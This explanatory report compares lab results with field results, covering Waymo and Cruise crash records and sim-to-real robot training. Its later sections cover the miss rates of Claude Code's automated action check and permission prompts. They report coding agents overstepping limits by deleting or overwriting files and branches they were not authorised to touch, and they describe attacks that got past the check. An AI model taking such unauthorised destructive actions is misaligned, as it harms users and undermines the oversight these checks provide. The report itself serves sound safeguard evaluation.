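An independent study by IIHS found a smaller overall reduction in crashes than Waymo had. Its researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was less data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. For injury crashes, however, IIHS found an 81% reduction, very close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo's cars seem to be better at avoiding harmful crashes than minor ones.

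Electrek notes that a larger share of crashes occurred in the dark for Waymo than for human drivers. This may be because taxis do more of their driving at night. Waymo cannot adjust its benchmark for time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages.

### Predictions against the record

The replayed crashes predicted the pattern of Waymo's later record quite well. They suggested that the software would avoid most of the crashes that human drivers start and would have most trouble with vehicles that hit it from behind. Waymo's counts of injury crashes over 271.3 million miles look like this:

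| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of the injury crashes that remain. In Jang's data on the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars, the automated car struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck it. Human drivers, taken together, strike from behind as often as they are struck.

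The match between the 82% of responder crashes avoided in simulation and the 82% reduction in injury crashes is a coincidence, not a precise confirmation. The first figure comes from 39 fatal crashes, and the second from about 1,000 expected injury crashes of all kinds. The prediction about deaths is still untested, because Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crash rates.

In another comparison, the field result was much better than the simulation. Schwall and colleagues counted eight airbag-level crashes, five of them simulated, or about 1.3 per million miles. Waymo's rate in Phoenix is now 0.30, against a human benchmark of 1.32. The mix of crashes has also changed. Five of the eight were angled collisions, which are typical of intersections, but only 12 of Waymo's 79 airbag crashes across all cities now occur at intersections. The simulation was not necessarily too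 pessimistic, because the software has improved since 2019 and the service area has grown. Only a comparison with the same software on the same roads could settle that. Still, the case shows that a published test result can understate what later versions achieve in the field.

### Cruise's claims and the October 2023 crash

In spring 2023, Cruise reported that over its first million driverless miles, nearly all in San Francisco, its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, 73% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury, and 92% fewer collisions in which they were the main contributor. On 27 September, it raised these figures to 65%, 74% and 94%, using a more precise benchmark (*Cruise's Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*).

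The benchmark came from 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco, which university researchers had recorded with instrumented cars. This avoids the problem of unreported crashes. *Cruise's Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* gives 11.76 crashes with a meaningful risk of injury per million miles, so a 74% reduction over a million miles means that Cruise had about three. For crashes in which the driver was the main contributor, Cruise assumed that humans were to blame in half of their crashes, or 32.45 per million miles, so its 94% reduction means about two. Such small numbers could easily have been twice as high by chance, and Cruise's own staff judged how much its cars had contributed to the crashes.

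On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) used outside investigations commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next. The Cruise car's software had tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, but did not account for a possible collision between them. The Cruise car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped.

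About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again. Its software had wrongly classified the event as a side impact and began to pull over, a standard maneuver meant to stop the car in a safer place. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped only because her body was making a wheel slip, which the software detected as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The investigators found no hardware or software fault. They wrote that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

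California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging, as Cruise later reported. The chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The company later gave up its robotaxi business.

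This crash alone does not prove that Cruise's collision rate was wrong. The rate would have counted it as one collision whether the car stayed where it was or dragged someone down the street. A replay that tests only whether a car avoids or softens a collision would also have missed the dragging. IIHS later counted 50 police-reportable Cruise crashes between 2021 and 2024, but could not calculate a rate because Cruise, unlike Waymo, had not supplied its mileage.

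### Why some systems held up

Stability control and emergency braking for rear-end crashes performed on the road as tests predicted because they act automatically in situations that closely resemble the tests, and the driver can do little to undo the benefit. Antilock brakes also worked as designed, but whether shorter stops reduce deaths depends on how people drive. Lane departure warnings depend even more on the driver. Emergency braking for pedestrians does not need the driver's cooperation, but its early tests were not done in the dark, when most pedestrian deaths occur.

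Waymo removed the driver, so nobody in the car can switch the system off or take more risks because of it. Other drivers can still run into its cars, which is why rear-end crashes improved least. Waymo could also check its simulations against a large amount of road driving, and its tests focused on avoiding collisions, which the field record also measures. Cruise's car failed just after a collision, when the software had to detect that its ordinary response had become dangerous.

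Waymo's results apply only within its operational design domain. They held in Atlanta, where the company reports 87% fewer injury crashes over its first 8.6 million miles. But Waymo has driven few freeway miles so far, and its cars use only roads it has mapped in advance, a limit analysts raised in Quartz (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, so the comparison leaves out a substantial part of ordinary driving.

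## Why do robots trained in simulation fail on hardware, and does randomizing the simulator help?

Robots trained in simulation fail on hardware because simulators get friction, delays and sensor readings slightly wrong, and because the robots often learn behavior that works only with those errors. Randomizing the simulator helps a lot if real conditions resemble some of the simulated ones. It can also make a robot slow or over-cautious, and it does little for conditions that nobody thought to vary.

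Waymo's safety studies used simulation to test finished software. Robotics researchers also use it for training, because real robots are slow and breakable, while a modern simulator can run thousands of virtual robots at once. The robot learns a policy, a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the robot attempts a task many times, and training adjusts the policy toward actions that earned more reward.

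### Where the gap comes from

Physical contact is especially hard to simulate. Real materials deform, and surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping, but simulators use simplified contact models to save computing time. As *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) explains, a grip that holds in simulation may therefore slip on hardware. Even a good model needs the right values for mass and friction, which are difficult to measure and change with wear.

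Most simulators also model motors as responding instantly. Real motors lag, messages between components arrive late, and a draining battery weakens the motors. Simulated sensors usually have simple random noise, whereas real sensor noise depends on temperature, lighting and the surface in view. Real camera images have lens flare and textures that basic graphics leave out.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on hardware. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that the gap can be small even when the simulator is inaccurate, as long as the policy is not sensitive to the simulator's errors. Similarly, a safeguard test only needs to copy the details of ordinary use that change the safeguard's decisions.

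Training makes a simulator's errors matter more, because it rewards whatever scores well in the simulator. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) showed this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* with a small two-wheeled robot. They bred controllers in simulators with sensor and motor noise set to zero, to the level measured on the real robot, or to double that level. In the noise-free simulator, one controller circled the arena by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot's turns varied, and it hit objects because the controller ignored one side. In the double-noise simulator, another controller relied on random jumps in its sensor readings to drive toward a light. On the real robot, which had fewer such jumps, it mostly jittered from side to side.

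The researchers scored how closely real behavior matched simulated behavior, out of 10. Obstacle avoidance averaged 6.2 with no noise, 8.0 with realistic noise and 6.8 with double noise, and light-seeking followed the same pattern. The scores were subjective and covered only five controllers per condition, but the two failures show how a policy can exploit either too little noise or too much.

### How domain randomization works

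Domain randomization varies the simulator's properties widely during training so that the real world falls within the range covered. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used it to teach a robot arm to push a puck to a target:

1. Choose what to vary. They chose 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the puck's friction, the table's height, sensor noise and the time between actions, which stands in for delay.
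2. Choose a range for each parameter. A recent drone-racing project, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), varied mass by 5% and thrust by 10% in either direction, and delay by up to 40 milliseconds.
3. Draw a random value for each parameter at the start of every episode, which is one attempt at the task. Peng and colleagues kept most values fixed until the episode ended, but varied the noise and delay at every step.
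4. Adjust the policy to raise its average reward across all the draws.

The quantity that training tries to maximize is

*J(π) = E[ R(π, μ) ], with μ drawn from ρ*

Here π is the policy, μ is one complete set of simulator settings, and ρ is the distribution from which μ is drawn. R(π, μ) is the policy's average total reward with those settings, and E is the average over draws of μ.

Settings that ρ never produces do not count toward J, so training does not optimize the policy for them. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained policies for a 3-inch racing drone and varied its parameters by up to 30%. When they simulated a 5-inch drone, whose parameters lay outside those ranges, these policies crashed in nearly every flight. Policies sometimes work in conditions outside their training ranges, as Peng and colleagues report, but training does not ensure it.

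Including the real conditions in ρ does not guarantee success either. If 5% of the draws resemble the real robot, a policy that fails in all of those and succeeds in all the others has a 95% success rate in training but fails on hardware. It can help to give the policy a memory of earlier steps, as Peng and colleagues did, so that it can infer the current friction or delay from the robot's responses and adjust.

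### Random textures and a Rubik's cube

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) randomized the appearance of simulated scenes in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to locate simple shapes on a table, using only crude simulated images with random colors, patterns, lights, camera positions and distracting objects. Its error averaged about 1.5 centimeters on real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimeters in simulation. That was accurate enough for a robot to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

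OpenAI trained its robot hand with simulator parameter ranges that widened automatically (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). Training began with a single simulator setup based on measurements of the real hand. The system repeatedly set one parameter to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. The range grew if the policy did well enough and shrank if it did badly.

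On a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions, a policy trained with manually chosen randomization ranges averaged 42.5 successes out of 50 in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. A policy trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged slightly fewer in simulation (40.5) but more on the real hand (13.3), so choosing between the two by simulation score would have meant picking the one that did worse on hardware. Much longer training with automatic ranges raised the real-hand average to 32.0.

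The researchers also retested a policy from their earlier work. It had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand but now averaged 4.0, presumably because they had since changed the hand and its setup. Each average comes from ten trials, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but a policy that transfers successfully to hardware can evidently perform worse there later.

For the Rubik's cube, the best policy completed half of a fixed scramble in 6 of 10 trials and all of it in 2 of 10. (Scrambling a solved cube takes the same skill as solving a scrambled one.) These results also depended on a cube with built-in sensors that measured how far each face had turned. When the system had to estimate this from camera images, it completed half of the scramble in 2 trials and all of it in none.

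### Transfer in 2025 and 2026

Randomization can still decide whether a policy works at all. Ferede and colleagues compared how many gates their 3-inch drone passed in 12 seconds, with three real flights per policy:

| Variation in training | Gates in simulation | Gates in real flight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5–7 |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 |

The gap between simulation and hardware was smallest with 30% variation, but the drone passed the most real gates with 10%, so a smaller gap does not always mean better performance on hardware. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomization stayed upright in simulation about as well as the other policies but fell immediately on the real bicycle.

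Training entirely in simulation can now match or beat training on real examples. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), robot arms picked up and placed objects in four real environments, with 120 trials per policy. The best simulation-trained policies clearly outperformed leading policies trained on large sets of real demonstrations. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid robot succeeded in 67% of real trials after training on 800 simulated demonstrations per task, compared with 47% after 100 real ones. When the researchers moved the robot's starting point, the table or the objects, the success rates were 69% with simulated training and 23% with real training.

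Much of that advantage seems to come from the number of demonstrations. With only 100 simulated demonstrations per task, the humanoid succeeded 43% of the time, slightly less often than with 100 real ones. Simulation helps because it makes another 700 demonstrations easy to produce.

Results still vary widely. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026), a system trained on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task averaged only 35% on a real arm. All five policies in *SO-101 Bench* (2026) did better in simulation than on the real robot, although they ranked in the same order in both.

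### Measuring first and adding real data

Researchers can also measure the real system and fit the simulator to it, which is called system identification, instead of randomizing over many possible values. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compared the two approaches on a pendulum whose mass and length were unknown to the training program. Scores were negative, and closer to zero was better. Without measurements, the policy scored −771. Randomizing over a wide range that included the true values barely helped (−749), while fitting the simulator to ten short measurement runs raised the score to −344. Once measurements were available, adding randomization made the policy worse.

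The setup of this comparison gave measurement an advantage. The "real" pendulum was a second simulator that obeyed the same equations, so only its mass and length had to be learned. A real robot has effects that are missing from the simulator's equations, and no choice of mass and length can correct for those. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more useful on real robots, and recommend measuring what one can and randomizing the rest. Developers usually calibrate a simulator before randomizing it, according to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021).

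Training on a mix of real and simulated data also helps. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) reports that adding simulated data to real data improved performance by an average of 38%. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the success rates across six real tasks as 45% before and 83% after, so the gain was 38 percentage points. In *InstructMove* (2026), adding 200 real demonstrations to 2,000 simulated ones raised the number of successful reaches for an object from 28 to 34 out of 50, and successful lifts from 15 to 18. The equivalent for an agent safeguard would be to add recorded actions from ordinary use to a set of invented ones.

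### What randomization costs

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a policy that must handle very different conditions tends to choose actions that are safe in all of them, which makes it cautious even under normal conditions. Ferede and colleagues' drone averaged about 7.1 meters per second with 10% variation and 6.4 with 30%. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a walking policy's error in following its target speed was lowest after training with a middle range, at 0.20 meters per second, compared with 0.35 for a narrow range and 0.27 for a wide one. A safeguard trained on implausibly varied dangers could likewise become over-cautious and block more harmless actions.

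The other drawback of randomization is a false sense of coverage. When Tobin and colleagues left distracting objects out of training, the network's error on real images with such objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimeters, even though they still randomized textures, lights and camera positions. Automatic widening doesn't solve this, because it adjusts only the parameters that someone has chosen to randomize.

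### From robots to agents

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied randomization to AI agents. They took 199 tasks that each required the right call to a software tool and altered them in 22 ways, based on documented failures such as typing errors and timeouts. Across 21 models, changes to the wording of requests and descriptions reduced accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Runtime errors reduced it by about 30 points, and misleading tool names and descriptions by about 40. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

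They then trained a small model on altered tasks. Its accuracy on altered test tasks rose from 40% to 46%, and its accuracy on the original tasks did not fall. It also handled runtime errors better, although its training included none, because it more often made a call after an error. The cases with no call fell from 380 to about 240, but wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. For an agent that can delete files, a wrong call may be much worse than no call.

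AgentRobustBench measures whether agents choose the right tool for single requests. It doesn't test long sessions or whether safeguards stop harmful actions, but its method can be extended to both.

When developers randomize conditions to train a safeguard, average performance across those conditions is a reasonable target, and they can include rare, difficult conditions far more often than users meet them. When they randomize conditions to test a safeguard, the average is only as meaningful as the mix of conditions, and it can hide the conditions in which the safeguard fails. Developers therefore also need to report the spread and the worst case. They should also test with variations that were absent from training, because otherwise a high score may only show that the safeguard has learned patterns specific to the test generator.

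### A randomized safeguard test

Suppose a tester wants to evaluate an automated action check. The tester replays recorded agent sessions in a sandbox, inserts harmful actions modeled on real incidents, and varies five things:

| What varies | First band | Second band |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request | Specific | Vague, such as "clean up" |
| Tool names | Descriptive | Abbreviated or misleading |
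| Error message before the harmful action | None | Timeout, refused login or failed check |
| Hazard frequency | 1 harmful action in 10 | 1 in 200 |
| Session length | 20 actions | 200 actions |

For each session, a program randomly picks the wording, names and messages within the chosen ranges. Error messages are on the list because agents sometimes respond to an error with a risky workaround, like the agent in Anthropic's log that skipped verification after a failed check. How often hazards appear matters for a check that considers earlier actions, and even more for a person answering permission prompts, who may stop paying attention when harm is rare.

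The two bands for each of the five settings give 32 combinations. With 20 harmful actions in each, the test has 640 harmful actions. It also needs many harmless actions, to measure false alarms and to make the harmful ones realistically rare. In the half of the test where 1 action in 200 is harmful, including 320 harmful actions requires 64,000 actions in total.

A person has to confirm that the rewording doesn't change the right answer. For example, "Clean up old branches" does not clearly authorize deleting branches from a shared server, but a request that lists those branches and says to delete them does. The check should allow the second deletion, so allowing it shouldn't count as a miss.

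Suppose that wording and session length turn out to matter most, with these invented results:

| Request and session | Harmful actions | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, short | 160 | 152 | 95% |
| Vague, short | 160 | 144 | 90% |
| Specific, long | 160 | 140 | 88% |
| Vague, long | 160 | 88 | 55% |

The check catches 82% of harmful actions overall, but 72 of its 116 misses come from long sessions with vague requests. A check that caught 82% in every row would have the same average but protect users in the last row much better. The average also weights all rows equally. If long sessions with vague requests produced half of all harmful actions in ordinary use, and the other rows produced 20%, 15% and 15% in the order shown, the catch rate would be 73%.

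The worst of the 32 results can be low by chance, because each is based on only 20 harmful actions. If the check's true catch rate were 82% in every combination, the lowest result would be 65% or less about five times in six. The tester should therefore rerun the worst combinations with new cases before concluding that the check is weak there.

Replaying recorded sessions lets the tester control how often hazards occur, but it can't show what an agent does after an action is blocked. That requires a live agent in the sandbox, and the agent may attempt more or fewer harmful actions than planned. The test also covers only the settings on its list. None of the five would have produced the command that redefined $HOME in the Codex deletions, and none represents a user who turns the check off. Incident reports can supply new settings, but only after the harm has happened.

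## Do agent safeguards show the same gap?

Claude Code's safeguards are the best documented, and they show part of the gap between efficacy and effectiveness. Users often turn permission prompts off or approve them by habit. The automated check that has largely replaced the prompts missed 6% of harmful actions in one test and 81% in another. Most of that difference comes from the choice of test cases, so it does not measure how much worse the check performs in ordinary use than in tests.

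### From prompts to an automated check

Permission prompts kept people from starting a large task and walking away, and some users bypassed the prompts altogether, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In March 2026, Anthropic added auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with an automated check of the agent's actions. On August 14, it became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, as Anthropic had announced a week earlier in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It is now the default for terminal sessions in general, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

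The check has two stages. In the first, a model quickly answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage. If the model flags an action, it receives the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode also suspends very broad standing rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands run without the check.

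### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic published these results in March:

| Test cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |
| 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |

The second stage removed about 810 of 850 false alarms but let more harmful actions through. Using both stages may still prevent more harm overall, because the first stage alone would have blocked about one harmless action in 12, probably too many for users to tolerate.

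A miss rate of 17% means the check missed about 9 of the 52 cases of overreach. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 9% to 30%, so the true rate for such cases could be nearly twice the published one. This interval accounts only for chance, not for how the cases were selected. They came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the check to detect.

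The check caught a larger share of the synthetic leaks than of the real overreach, even though many of the leaks were disguised. This is probably because sending secrets to an unknown address looks wrong whatever the user requested, while whether an action is overreach depends on what the user meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to the agent overwriting version history on a shared server.

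### A harder test of the same check

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April 2026 with 128 requests. The agent had to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files, always with similar targets nearby that the user had not authorized it to touch. Most requests were deliberately vague about the action or its target. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. The check stopped 27 of the unsafe actions and missed the other 115 (81%).

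Incomplete coverage explains part of this. The check does not review edits inside the project folder, so 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) never reached it, including 51 unsafe ones. It also missed 64 (70%) of the 91 unsafe actions that did reach it. With complete coverage and the same catch rate, it would have stopped about 42 of the 142 unsafe actions.

The check also blocked 32% of the safe actions it reviewed, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's test. The agent safely completed 38 of 128 tasks without any approval and only 42 with the check.

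Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a different workload and do not regard the results as contradictory. Anthropic's cases were accidents from everyday work, whereas Ji and colleagues' cases placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The check receives the agent's commands but not their output, so it may be unable to distinguish the user's job from another with a similar name. Vague instructions do not seem to be the main problem, since the miss rate was 81% for explicit instructions and 88% for the vaguest, with no clear trend in between.

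The test used one agent model and ran each request once. Another AI model judged which actions were unsafe, although a person agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions. The researchers warn against applying their rates to ordinary use. The test resembles nighttime tests of pedestrian emergency braking, which reveal a serious weakness but don't measure how often drivers meet those conditions.

A follow-up, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examined how often agents overreach when nothing checks their actions. It gave 2,208 versions of 69 tasks to five combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code and Codex, with confirmation turned off. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 56% to 68% of runs, depending on the combination. Unclear targets made this much more likely. The study helps predict how many harmful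 actions agents attempt, but it doesn't measure how many a safeguard would catch.

### Later versions and retests

Since April, Anthropic has given the check more information about the context of each action, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check, shared some of its successful attacks with Anthropic, and then tested the improved version. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Apollo had kept secret, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This suggests that the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were synthetic and unusually malicious, so 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

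Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval. He is less sure that it stops malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads. None of the 720 such attacks in a test commissioned by Anthropic succeeded, but he wants independent confirmation. He also doubts that any version of the check could stop a harmless-looking command that runs a malicious package.

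Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar test in *Shall We Approve?*. In 102 tasks, an ordinary request led the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. In 682 other tasks with more varied dangers, the rates were 14.8% and 19.7%.

They then replaced the check in Claude Code with one that first runs each command in a sandbox and examines what it does. Harm fell to 6.9% of the tasks with hidden dangers and 10.0% of the others. Judging a command by its text therefore seems a serious limitation. But the researchers ran auto mode with a reviewing model from OpenAI instead of Anthropic's own, and the comparison without approval used different agent software, so their results are better evidence about the design than about the exact product Anthropic's customers use.

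### How well people catch dangerous commands

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not that it measured how they responded to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, barely more than the check alone.

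Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's catch rate did not change with session length. Approval fatigue would produce such a decline among testers, but it may not be the only cause, because those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

The experiment tested people and the check on the same commands, which makes it much more informative than two separate tests. Still, the testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, and people may read prompts more carefully when a mistake would destroy their own work. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas Ji and colleagues used commands whose danger depended on who owned the target. An 89% catch rate on clearly dangerous commands is weak evidence of the catch rate on commands like theirs.

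### What users do with the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. This rate doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they miss. If only one prompt in 1,000 concerned a harmful action, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they consider plans more carefully than prompts. But the difference is weak evidence that they are careless with prompts, because people also reject harmless plans that aren't what they wanted.

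Before the default changed, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had a standing rule that allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that allowed nearly as much. With such rules, many dangerous commands would never have produced a prompt.

Companies also combine the automated check with other safeguards. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid the most dangerous commands in their settings, and that one engineer returns to manual approval when the agent's work affects other teams. A low rate of harm at such a company could not be credited to the check alone.

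The number of blocks is also a poor measure of success. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check works. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. If Gusto's sessions are that long and its false alarm rate is similar, false alarms alone could explain the figure.

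### Which factor each figure measures

The published figures fit into the formula for the share of harm prevented as follows:

| Figure | Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 64% of unsafe actions reached the check | Coverage of the check | 142 unsafe actions in the test by Ji and colleagues |
| 48% of users had very broad standing rules | Lower coverage of the prompts | Command-line users, June 2026 |
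| 75% of sessions did not start with checks bypassed | Sessions with the prompts on | Interactive sessions before the default changed |
| 13.6% of dangerous commands stopped | Catch rate of the prompts | 1,053 paid testers |
| 89% of dangerous commands stopped | Catch rate of the check | The same 1,053 commands |
| 83% of overreach stopped | Catch rate of the check | 52 cases from Anthropic employees |
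| 30% of unsafe actions stopped | Catch rate of the check | 91 reviewed actions in the test by Ji and colleagues |

The 97% approval rate and the 0.4% false alarm rate are not factors, although both can affect how people use a safeguard. The table does not include the share of blocks that hold.

Multiplying the 64%, 75% and 83% figures does not give a valid estimate of how much harm the check prevents, because they describe different people, tasks and even safeguards. The result would be 40%, or 14% with the 30% catch rate. The 75% is the share of sessions that used prompts, not the automated check, which Anthropic introduced partly so that fewer people would bypass approval. The 64% comes from tasks in which important records were stored in the project folder, where the check does not review edits. In a typical software project, a larger share of the harmful actions might reach the check.

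Ji and colleagues' own figures can be multiplied because they describe the same actions. The check received 91 of 142 unsafe actions (64%) and stopped 27 of those 91 (30%). Multiplying the two rates gives 19%, the share of all 142 unsafe actions that it stopped. To calculate this share for ordinary use, a company would have to follow one representative set of harmful actions through every step. It could also compare harm directly between sessions with different safeguards, as Anthropic has begun to do, but users who choose different modes may also give their agents different work.

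### Reports of lost files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports about agents that misused files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing harm. Where the researchers could tell whether the damage was reversible, 40% of cases were at least partly unrecoverable, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

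The reports show that several factors in the formula can fail in practice. In 77 reports, coverage failed because a restriction on one of the agent's tools did not apply to another tool that could do the same thing. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval. In 31, a prompt appeared but did not make clear what the command would do, so even a careful reader could have approved it. These groups overlap because a report can have several causes.

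Such reports cannot show how common each failure is, because people are more likely to publish a dramatic loss than a small one, and nobody reports the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Zhong and colleagues found 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex, but those counts cannot show which agent was more dangerous without data on how much people used each. The collection ended the month auto mode launched, so it contains almost no evidence about the automated check.

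Combining the reports with usage figures can also be misleading. Users had let the agent act without approval in 28% of the reports, and 25% of Claude Code sessions started with checks bypassed. These similar percentages don't show that bypassing approval adds hardly any risk, because the reports cover 13 agents over two years and include weaknesses that harmed nobody, while the usage figure covers one agent in 2026.

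Individual cases are informative only with details about the safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, a developer lost the directory while testing Claude's protections against deletion. That loss counts against a check's catch rate only if the check reviewed the command.

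## How do selected participants and expert operators inflate test results?

A safeguard can look better in a test than it is if the participants are at low risk, experts operate it, or hazards appear far more often than in ordinary use. Hazard frequency seems especially important for permission prompts. In three studies where at least a third of the proposed actions were harmful, people stopped 45% to 66% of the harmful ones. Anthropic's paid testers, who each saw only one dangerous command, stopped 13.6% of these commands.

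### Safer patients and better surgeons

Carotid endarterectomy is surgery to clear a narrowed artery in the neck and prevent a stroke. Two large trials, NASCET and ACAS, showed that it worked for selected patients at hospitals that had to show excellent results before taking part. Wennberg and colleagues (1998) then counted deaths among all 113,300 patients who had the operation in 1992 and 1993 under Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people.

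| Patients and hospitals | Died within 30 days |
|---|---|
| ACAS trial | 0.1% |
| NASCET trial | 0.6% |
| Medicare patients at hospitals from the trials | 1.4% |
| Medicare patients at other hospitals, many operations | 1.7% |
| Medicare patients at other hospitals, average number | 1.9% |
| Medicare patients at other hospitals, few operations | 2.5% |

These figures partly separate the effect of patient selection from the effect of the operators. Among Medicare patients in general, the death rate at the trial hospitals was more than twice the NASCET rate, so a difference between hospitals can't explain that part of the gap. Patient selection probably explains much of it, although surgeons who had not operated in the trials may have done some of these operations. The operators mattered too. After adjustment for other differences, the risk of death at trial hospitals was 43% lower than at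 the hospitals with the fewest operations and 15% lower than at the busiest other hospitals, though the confidence interval for the second figure reached zero.

In ordinary practice, mortality after carotid endarterectomy fell slowly. *Surgeon Case Volume and 30-Day Mortality after Carotid Endarterectomy* (Kumamaru, Jalbert and colleagues, 2015) reports that 1.40% of Medicare patients died within 30 days of the operation in 2001–2002 and 1.17% in 2007–2008. Throughout this period, the risk of death was higher for patients whose surgeons had done fewer than ten of these operations in the previous year.

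For an agent safeguard, the closest equivalent of a low-risk patient is a well-run software project. The real cases Anthropic used to test its automated check came from its own employees, who probably give more precise instructions than most users and keep more of their work under version control. The check may make different mistakes on a home computer full of family photographs, and they may be harder to undo.

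### A reading aid in routine use

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist to examine. In an early study, *Screening Mammography with Computer-Aided Detection* (Freer and Ulissey, 2001), radiologists read 12,860 mammograms unaided and then looked again with the software's marks. They found 41 cancers unaided and 49 after the second look, an increase of almost 20%.

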